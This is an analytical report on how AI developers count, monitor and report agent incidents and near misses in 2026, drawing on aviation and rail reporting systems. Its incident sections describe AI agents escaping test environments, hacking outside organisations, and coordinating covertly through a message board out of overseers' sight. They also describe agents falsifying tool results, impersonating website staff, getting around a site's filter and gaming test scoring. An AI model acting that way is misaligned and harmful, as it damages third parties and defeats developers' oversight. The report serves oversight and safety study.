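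By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April it froze changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from rewarding cheating to being broken, and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

This percentage does not measure how much the models misbehaved. A broken task may do little harm, but a single environment that rewards cheating could affect a model's behavior in many settings. To find out how bad the effects could be, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that its checks had identified as vulnerable to cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other simulated systems. Anthropic ran several of its public models through the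 same simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

Some of the failures in this review were human errors. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has not said how many.

Errors like these also inflate the count of false positives. Suppose a monitor flags 100 environments, of which 60 really are flawed. Reviewers correctly dismiss the other 40 but also dismiss 10 of the flawed ones. The records now show 50 false positives instead of 40. If engineers use those records to make the monitor less sensitive, they will partly be tuning it to miss real flaws. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

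Most monitoring figures don't show what share of attempts failed, but one set of figures from training does. When Anthropic used automated tools to review several hundred thousand training transcripts from Mythos Preview, it found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and successful attempts in about 0.01%, so about four out of five attempts failed. This ratio leaves out any attempts that the review missed, and a failed attempt doesn't necessarily mean that a safeguard worked, since the model may just have tried something ineffective.

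### Filters on public products

Public products have a different mix of problems, because some users want the AI to do harm. These products also rely more on classifiers that act before the user gets an answer.

Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with more safeguards on the same underlying model. When its cybersecurity or biology classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of interactions, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw it on about 8% of the tasks in its main benchmark.

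The two figures are compatible. A benchmark task may involve several interactions, and benchmarks probably contain more difficult technical work than ordinary use does. Nobody was trying to misuse the model in this benchmark, so nearly all of the triggers behind the 8% figure were probably false positives.

Even an accurate classifier will produce mostly false positives if real misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 95% of those and 4% of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 dangerous requests and about 40,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in 420 stops a dangerous request. If the developer halves the false-positive rate, the number of blocks falls by almost half, although the classifier still stops as many dangerous requests.

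Comparing versions of one model with different safeguards shows more clearly how much false positives reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two have the same underlying model, and the difference came from cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The score does not show how often the safeguards triggered, because an older model takes over those tasks and can still solve some of them. If the older model was 50 percentage points less likely than Mythos 5.1 to solve them, the safeguards affected about 10% of tasks.

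Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. Anthropic says in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it has temporarily chosen a wider safety margin while it works to reduce false positives. A rise in blocks after such a decision would not indicate whether more people were attempting misuse.

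Some filters also act without the user's knowledge. The wiki jc-aiwiki describes a safeguard in Fable 5 that limits help with developing advanced AI models. It was expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations would not be notified. Users who don't know a filter has acted cannot report a false positive, so the developer loses one of its few independent checks.

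A low number of flags can also mean that nobody was recording them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this happened with Anthropic's biological filters.

Developers sometimes ban accounts as well as blocking individual requests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists OpenAI's regular reports on disrupted malicious uses as one of the company's strengths. Such reports can show what kinds of misuse occur, but the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how many people are involved, since one person can open many accounts. A ban stops future misuse from that account but does not undo what the user has already done.

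#### Problems that people report first

Sidhu and colleagues cite a 38.3% figure from a 2025 cloud-service study by Yan and colleagues, in which monitors reported about 62 of every 100 known incidents. The monitors' detection probability could be higher or lower. If they would have detected half of the other 38 a little later, they would have caught about 81 of the 100. If there were another 50 incidents that nobody noticed, the 62 reports would cover only 41% of all 150.

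These incidents differ from the ones OpenAI looks for in its coding agents because customers quickly complain when a cloud service stops working. A user may have nothing to complain about if an agent uses a password without permission and then finishes the job correctly. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread thinly across many people, in which case they depend entirely on reports from those affected.

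### Whether any of the figures are comparable

The figures differ in what they count, and most leave out something that a reader would need to estimate the number of missed problems:

| Figure | Exposure | Coverage | Severity scale | Reviewer | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal:** OpenAI's coding agents, March 2026 | Tens of millions of runs in five months | Over 99.9% | Levels, including moderate and highest | AI monitor, then safety and security staff | Exact number of runs, share of alerts from tests, miss rate |
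| **Internal:** OpenAI's long-running model, July 2026 | Limited use, no total | No percentage | Misses described as low-severity | AI monitor and staff | All counts and rates |
| **Internal:** Anthropic's agents, 2026 | No total beside the rates | From 0.02% to all, by type of traffic | Types of behavior | AI monitors, with people reading about 50 runs a week | Number of completions, exact rates |
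| **Training:** Anthropic's environments, spring 2026 | Environments in use, no total | Automated review of all environments | None | AI monitors, then people | Number of flags wrongly dismissed |
| **Public:** Fable 5's filters | Interactions or benchmark tasks | No percentage | None | Automatic classifiers | Share of triggers that were real problems |
| **Public:** Cloud services, 2025 | Known incidents | No percentage | None given with the 38.3% | Monitors and people | Incidents that nobody noticed |

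The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show whose agents behave better. If OpenAI monitored 50 million runs, its 1,000 moderate alerts amount to 0.002% of runs. Anthropic's upper limit for attempts to get around restrictions is five times as high, at 0.01% of completions, and with 100 completions per run, the gap could grow to a factor of 500. But Anthropic's actual rate may be below that limit, and its figure may include minor attempts that OpenAI would rate below moderate, while OpenAI's figure includes deliberate tests.

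Anthropic's successive system cards are easier to compare, because they use the same unit and broadly the same monitoring system. Each gives only an upper limit of 0.01%, so comparing them could reveal a large deterioration, such as a rise to 0.1%, but not whether a model improved.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so their Terminal-Bench results are the closest thing to a fair comparison. The difference between their scores measures how much useful work the safeguards prevented, but not how much harm.

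## What look-back reviews and investigations found

None of the published monitoring figures show how many problems the monitors missed. A look-back review is a later search of stored records for problems that nobody noticed at the time. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each searched old records of their AI agents and found serious failures that no count of caught problems had included.

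A review can search only the records someone kept, and developers don't always keep the useful ones. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges with its models. The Next Web reports that the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flags. Reviewers therefore have to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what the classifiers would have caught.

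### Anthropic's first search

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents involving six runs, out of 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access, or about 4 runs per 100,000.

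In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, knew about it. Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations.

In the most serious incident, four runs attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package, which stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

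These were harm events, and they happened in tests that Anthropic deliberately ran without the classifiers and monitoring it uses on public products. The figure of 4 per 100,000 is therefore not a failure rate for deployed products, and multiplying it by the number of conversations people have with Claude would be meaningless.

The headline rate doesn't describe the tests very well either, because the misconfiguration may have affected only some of the 141,006 runs. If 2,000 of them had an open connection, six bad runs would be 300 per 100,000, about 70 times the headline rate. The headline rate would then mostly measure how often somebody left a connection open, while the higher rate would measure how Claude behaved in those runs.

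The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found all three on the second day of searching. So the evidence had been easy to find for months, but nobody had looked for it. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

PyPI, the public registry where Claude published the package, removed it automatically. This was a safeguard catch, though a late one, and it was recorded in PyPI's log rather than the developer's. PyPI had no obvious way to know that an AI developer needed to hear about it.

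### A wider search

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, Anthropic found some that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when the company knows about it.

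The July search used an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked some of them. This was a failure of coverage, because even a perfect reviewer would have missed the January incident without the transcript.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training records and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported in September that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

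The search found the four known incidents again, which tests it in much the same way as planting known cases, but four is a small sample. A search that finds only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The test is also weaker because the people who designed the search knew what those four incidents looked like. If the search had a 50% chance of finding each incident, we would expect it to have missed four others.

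The larger search also shows how easily a rate can change when the behavior hasn't. Seven bad runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the July figure. Yet Anthropic had found one more incident, not fewer. Nearly all the added transcripts came from activity in which this kind of accident was unlikely or impossible. (A transcript and a test run may not be the same unit either, since one run can produce several logs.)

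Milder events could have been far more common. Anthropic wrote in August that monitors had searched its recent internal tests and found several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the test environment. These near misses were of almost the same type as the four incidents. Similar ones might have warned Anthropic earlier, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the runs had ended.

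#### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic accepted those statements as sincere. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

By September Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. It now thought that Claude had tended to misread or disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

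The model that stopped its attack also proved less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted it from different points in the original transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. A case report describes only one of the outcomes the same situation could have produced, and readers can easily mistake a good outcome for reliable behavior.

### Which safeguards would have worked

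Anthropic said in July that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior in all three incidents. In September it reported results for individual safeguards, which were more mixed:

| Safeguard | Result on the three main incidents |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto-mode classifiers for coding agents | Would have blocked two |
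| New monitors that review the model's reasoning afterward | Would have caught two |
| New monitors that block actions live | Catch the behavior reliably |

The monitors that review reasoning caught two of the three incidents but missed the one with the malicious package, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. With so few cases, their true detection probability could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. For the same reason, the Fable 5 classifiers' perfect score is weak evidence about their general reliability.

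Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents, so it knew what they had to catch. As with OpenAI's replays, success on known cases is weak evidence about undiscovered failures. A test on an old transcript also doesn't show what Claude would have tried after being blocked.

Still, the results bear on deployed products. All four incidents needed a test that told Claude to attack something, an internet connection that should have been closed, and the absence of the normal safeguards. None of these conditions would apply to someone using Claude for office work, and Anthropic considers similar behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

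### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The incident that prompted Anthropic's search had a longer history than OpenAI knew when disclosing it. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a difficult cybersecurity test, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and they began using it to leave each other messages. OpenAI later dated the first message to May 12, during training.

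People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble several times before the intrusion.

In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 were not aware of the board or its significance. This is the warning that a near-miss system would most likely have relayed. Nobody outside had reported any harm, so there was no obvious reason to start an emergency response. A short report that agents had communicated and accessed the internet, when the setup allowed neither, could have reached the security leaders six weeks before the intrusion.

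On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognized that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, but responders did not discover this until July.

In a table of monitoring results, June 27 would look like a success, since the alert was correct and people traced it to the right test. Staff let the run continue, so under a near-miss system that only covers events they stop, they would not have reported it. If the system required them to report every confirmed breach of isolation, whatever they decided to do about it, somebody could have connected this one with the observation from May.

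The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash late on July 4. An alert the next day led responders to evidence that the service had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and informed the software's maker. Tests resumed on July 7, on a rebuilt copy. By the end of July 8, agents had regained internet access and set up another message board.

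A near-miss system could have given responders the history of the problem, although this time they already had a security incident open and did not need the system to alert them. All three warnings involved Artifactory, and searching earlier reports for that word would have shown responders that the agents had been communicating there for weeks. They might then have asked why the agents kept doing it, as well as how to close the latest gap.

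From July 11 to July 13, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice at the time. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. A new internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On July 20, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realized they were probably looking at the same incident. By then the harm had been done, so a near-miss system could have saved only a few days of investigation.

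#### Hindsight and the missing alerts

The sequence makes the on-call decision of June 27 look worse than it may have looked at the time. Suppose staff had received 200 similar alerts that year and 199 had been false alarms. Stopping the run every time would have meant 199 unnecessary interruptions to prevent one intrusion. That might well be worth it for a powerful cyberattack model, but judging that requires knowing about all 200 alerts. An investigation of one intrusion mostly collects the alerts that preceded it.

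OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' written reasoning on employees' use of coding agents, where it reported coverage above 99.9% in March. That figure did not include the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were in training and testing. Anthropic's internal monitoring was also more thorough for coding agents than for evaluations by outside partners. Both companies did less monitoring of tests that they were deliberately running with fewer safeguards.

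OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging, but an alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and somebody had already received a correct alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach. OpenAI's new plan addresses this by making unauthorized coordination between agents a reason to escalate. OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false positive within 30 minutes of a severe alert.

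An escape from a test environment on September 20 suggests that responding to an incident is harder than detecting it. Parekh (2026), summarizing Fortune's reporting in the blog post *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, says that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes but that staff did not stop the training until two and a half hours later. That delay is short compared with the eight days between the first code execution at Hugging Face and OpenAI's July 19 alert, but much longer than the 30 minutes in the plan.

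### What outside investigators could check

Most of this sequence rests on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their conclusions that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

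METR's investigation covered June 26 to July 13 and relied almost entirely on records from July 7 onward. It excluded the observation in late May, the events after July 13, and OpenAI's own response. METR saw one transcript from June 26, which confirms that agents had obtained administrator access and were already using a message board. METR could not confirm who at OpenAI knew what, or why the on-call staff let the run continue.

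OpenAI's account of these warnings is more believable because it is unflattering. A company trying to hide its mistakes would probably not have volunteered that its staff recognized the message board two weeks before the attack. But only OpenAI can say whether there were other warnings.

METR lists further limits on its findings:

- It could not query the research model responsible for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away.
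- Its data captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and some communication happened elsewhere.
- At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out more sophisticated ones.
- The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. That model had taken part in the incident, made errors in the analysis, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.
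- OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published text, apart from the scope and terms of the work.

METR also says it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators again. It says this affected some decisions during drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions.

The investigators' understanding also depended on which transcripts they saw. OpenAI first provided about 285, selected because they contained signs of the intrusion, which made them a poor guide to what agents were doing the rest of the time. On the last visit it provided 1,196, selected by searching for use of the message board, whether or not an agent had joined the attack. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes one of the investigators as saying that their understanding "shifted greatly" once they had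 the fuller data.

Jackson and Ford object more generally that the company that built the model decided who could investigate and what they could see. The investigation was still valuable. OpenAI's technical report explains the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the test online. METR found that the agents seemed to care more about how the test was scored, because they wrongly believed that a program would check how they had reached their answers. A developer who thought the agents only wanted the answers might hide the answers better without addressing the main motive.

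### Tens of thousands of incidents

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources.

The number includes incidents from both real use and internal testing, including tests designed to provoke misbehavior. It also includes both failed and successful attempts to get around a restriction. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

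An unsuccessful attempt in real use is a near miss, but an attempt in a test designed to provoke it is closer to a measurement. A count that combines the two rises whenever a company tests more. Mills gives a good example from Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5.5. In one experiment, the model could not complete its task without escaping its test environment, and it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs.

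The total also has no denominator, so it doesn't give a rate. Twenty thousand incidents would be 4% of 500,000 test runs but about 0.004% of 481 million transcripts. Mills's sources say companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehavior can produce a large count.

The report also does not contradict Anthropic's finding of only four serious incidents. Anthropic counted intrusions into outside systems of at least a certain severity, while Mills's sources counted nearly anything an evaluator would object to. Both numbers could describe the same set of transcripts.

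It isn't clear what to count, even for one agent on one website. Parekh relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's agents accessed a United Nations data site more than 16,000 times between April and June and got around a filter that was blocking them. That could count as one incident, 16,000, or one for each run. Similarly, OpenAI disclosed that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside websites, which might count as 53 harm events or a handful.

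People outside the developer can also look back at what its agents did. The activity in the UN case came to light through an independent report that used data from the research organization Transluce. Website owners keep logs too, and a developer's agents may appear in them even when the developer's own monitors recorded nothing unusual.

### An incident recorded by both sides

In October 2026, agents run by Trajectory Labs, a small company that tests AI systems, tried to find benchmark answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress. Both organizations later published accounts.

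Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, summarizes the two reports. Trajectory Labs had given the agents a task that required finding answers that did not exist, and told them never to give up. The agents probed Epoch AI's live site for hidden pages, tried to attack its database and impersonated members of its staff. Trajectory Labs tried to redirect them to a local copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice.

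Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events and states that the agents accessed no private data. The events were near misses if the only harm considered is access to private data, but someone who counts impersonation as a harm in itself would classify them differently.

Each organization knew things that the other could not. Epoch AI could see what reached its servers and check whether any private data had left, but it could not have seen the agents' instructions or known that oversight at Trajectory Labs had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Trajectory Labs disclosed that lapse in its own report. Without that report, a reader might blame the model. Epoch AI's account matters too, because otherwise readers would have to trust the company whose agents did the probing when it said that nothing was taken.

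The tester can also use a website's logs as a second list of problems to check its own monitor against. Like employees' reports, the list probably favors the most obvious cases, but it comes from someone with no stake in the monitor's reputation.

Neely thinks each organization had a strong reason to be open because it knew the other would publish. That incentive would not have worked in Anthropic's case, because the affected organizations didn't know anything had happened. Epoch AI wants testers to obtain consent beforehand, monitor the agents during the test and report fully afterward, so that website owners don't have to discover problems on their own.

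### Finding causes without knowing rates

The incidents of 2026 had different causes. A misconfiguration gave Claude internet access, while OpenAI's agents found their own way out of their test environment. Scientific American also reported that at Meta, a testing error gave a model internet access and the model then broke into another company. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Center, told the magazine that people had grouped the incidents together despite these differences. A company that counts them all as "escapes" might strengthen its test environments and still leave an internet connection open by mistake.

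Detailed accounts can also reveal a cause that several incidents share. Trajectory Labs' agents had an impossible task, and OpenAI's data suggest that this is a common trigger. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

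This is stronger evidence than a list of incidents that all involved impossible tasks, because it includes the tasks that caused less trouble. It doesn't prove that impossibility alone was responsible, since the unsolved tasks may differ in other ways and agents probably spent longer on them. It is still enough to act on, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved before giving it to a model with reduced safeguards.

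Investigators can also use incidents to design experiments that measure rates. Anthropic simulated the situation behind the malicious package and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These percentages apply to one artificial situation, which the newer models said they recognized as a simulation. Nobody knows how often real users create anything similar. Comparing the models this way is still more informative than counting each model's real incidents.

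Rates from different tests can vary widely even when the models are similar. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* gives the number of test runs as 122. That is about 16 actions per 100 runs, more than 3,600 times Anthropic's July figure of 4 bad runs per 100,000.

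Most of the gap probably comes from what each organization counted. The Institute counted individual actions, several of which could come from one run, while Anthropic counted runs in which a model broke into somebody's systems. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model also had internet access by design, but in Anthropic's tests it was supposed to have none.

Public collections of incidents are even less suitable for calculating rates. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference mostly reflects which company had published more detailed descriptions, so it does not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. METR also found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and included only the ones it considered most interesting.

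The companies continue to find older cases. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, which relays a Reuters report, says that OpenAI found further breaches of containment while reviewing the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic found an incident from January in August. The number of known cases for any month can therefore keep rising long after it ends, and an apparent fall in the most recent months may only mean that nobody has searched them properly yet.

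According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The log would need to include events like the one on June 27, when staff saw what the agents were doing and decided to let them continue. It would also need to include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which investigators rarely collect because they usually start from an incident and work backward.

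## Why people and companies report or stay silent

An engineer who reports a near miss has to admit that something went wrong, often because of their own mistake or a colleague's. Writing the report takes time, and a manager may hold it against them when deciding on promotions. If the engineer keeps quiet, probably nobody will know. But a report may get a fault fixed before it hurts someone, and an engineer who hides a problem will be in much more trouble if it comes out later.

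People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. In the survey of radiation staff, respondents expected few colleagues to report a problem that a routine check had caught, perhaps because staff would think the check had dealt with it.

Companies have similar worries on a larger scale. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, lists legal liability, regulatory scrutiny, reputational damage and competitive disadvantage among the reasons an AI developer might keep quiet. Customers may leave for a rival that has just as many problems but hasn't disclosed them. A developer that does report may learn something by investigating the event properly, gain a reputation for honesty, and get a lighter penalty than if somebody else had exposed the problem.

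Much of the benefit of reporting a near miss goes to other companies. Suppose ten developers use the same kind of monitor, and one of them discovers a flaw in it after a near miss. Reporting the flaw would cost that developer $30,000 in staff time and lost business and save the other nine $10,000 each. The developer therefore has a financial reason to stay silent, even though the ten together would gain $60,000. If all ten reported one such flaw a year, each would lose $30,000 and save $90,000. So it may help to share reports only with companies that contribute their own. Gailmard and colleagues similarly suggest offering access to pooled industry data as a reward for reporting.

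### When confessing pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, treat the decision as a choice between two penalties. Someone who has done something harmful can report it and pay r for certain, or keep quiet and pay a larger penalty s if the authorities find out, which happens with probability p. A person who cares only about the average cost will report if

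r ≤ ps.

For example, suppose an AI developer's agent leaks customer data. The fine is $1 million if the regulator discovers the leak on its own, which has a 20% chance of happening. Staying silent therefore costs the developer $200,000 on average, so it will report the leak if the fine for a reported leak is no more than $200,000.

If the regulator sets the reduced fine at $200,000, a leak still costs the developer $200,000 on average, so the developer has as much reason as before to prevent leaks. The regulator no longer has to investigate developers who confess. A lower fine would also produce reports, but would weaken the incentive to prevent leaks.

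Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why many people still keep quiet. Authorities often reduce the penalty only slightly for people who confess, even when people who keep quiet are far from certain to be punished. Some people underestimate the risk or don't realize they have broken a rule. Others know the authorities are unlikely to find out.

The last reason is a serious problem for near misses. Suppose a monitor blocks the leak. Nobody was harmed, so the fine for hiding the event might be only $50,000. The only trace is in the developer's own log, so an outsider might have a 1% chance of finding out. The expected fine for staying silent is then $500. If the report takes two days of an engineer's time, costing $2,000, the developer loses money by reporting even if the regulator charges nothing.

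Lighter penalties alone therefore won't produce many reports of near misses. The regulator has to offer something valuable in return or make silence riskier. If inspectors read enough of the logs to find 10% of such events, silence would cost $5,000, and the developer would save money by reporting.

In the model, the authorities also leave people alone once they have confessed. A real report may instead start an investigation that finds other problems, which gives a company another reason to keep quiet.

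### How pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA flight crashed into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had the same misunderstanding six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but the airlines had no system for passing such warnings to each other.

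The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill this gap. It takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, pays for it and describes it as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their own mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licenses.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

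1. A pilot sends NASA a report, with name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, NASA can send an alert, without the pilot's name, to an organization that is able to fix it.
3. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for detailed study. They may call the pilot to ask for missing details.
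4. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of the report, removes all identifying information from its records and destroys the original.
5. The records that analysts studied in detail go into a public database, without names.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but its alerts often reach someone who can. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport decided to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots wouldn't think the area was in use.

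The returned strip protects the pilot if the FAA discovers the mistake in some other way. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if the violation was accidental and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have sent the report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

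Filing a report is therefore a kind of insurance against suspension. If a pilot thinks there is a 5% chance that the FAA will notice a mistake and impose a suspension that costs $10,000 in lost pay, filing is worth $500 to the pilot. The risk is often real, because controllers and radar can detect many of a pilot's mistakes. An AI developer has much less to insure against when its monitor blocks an upload and nobody outside the company sees it.

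#### What the number of reports means

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, and more than two million between 1976 and the end of that year. Tamuz's warning about voluntary reports applies to these totals, which can change for reasons other than the safety of flying. The annual total fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic and there were fewer flights to report on.

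Dividing by the number of flights would help, but it wouldn't correct for changes in people's willingness to report. The waiver probably also affects which events people report, since a pilot who broke a rule has more to gain from it than one who noticed a badly placed sign. Gailmard and colleagues similarly argue that regulators cannot tell from reports how large an AI risk is unless they also know how much people use the systems.

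### Why few railroads have joined

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began testing a similar program for railroads in 2007. Workers report close calls to NASA, which removes the names and passes the reports to a team at the railroad. The team looks for causes and proposes fixes.

A railroad worker can face discipline from the railroad as well as from the government, so the railroad has to agree not to punish workers for what they report. According to NASA, a separate agreement for each site sets out who gets protection and when. Workers get no protection until their railroad signs, which makes the program much harder to expand than the aviation one, which pilots can use without their airline's agreement.

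Only 23 of nearly 800 US railroads had joined the program by August 2022, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Federal Railroad Administration* (2022). Railroads outside the program employed about 77% of eligible workers. Some of these railroads told GAO that they had similar systems of their own or were concerned about the program's confidentiality. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads*, updated in August 2026, lists 21 railroads, one of which is running only a limited pilot.

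The number has stayed low despite promises from the industry. After a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the six largest freight railroads all committed to joining. Norfolk Southern, whose train had derailed, acted first, with a one-year pilot for about 1,000 engineers and conductors (Funk, 2024). CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* reports that BNSF, another large railroad, also began a partial trial, but that talks on full membership collapsed in 2025. The railroads complained that the program was slow and no better than their own systems.

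Even where a railroad has signed on to confidentiality and protection from discipline, workers may not believe the promise. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found that workers at three sites of one large railroad doubted both protections. The railroad had planned the pilot for 12 months and had a history of dropping safety programs after a year. Reports often lacked the detail that teams needed to analyze them. The evaluators collected their evidence in the first nine months, which may explain some of the distrust. The FRA's original trial of the program lasted five years, partly because trust takes time to build.

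The pilot program also had a smaller version of the problem that preceded the TWA crash. One site's team discovered that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it locally. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other sites probably had the same problem, but nobody had proposed correcting it at those sites.

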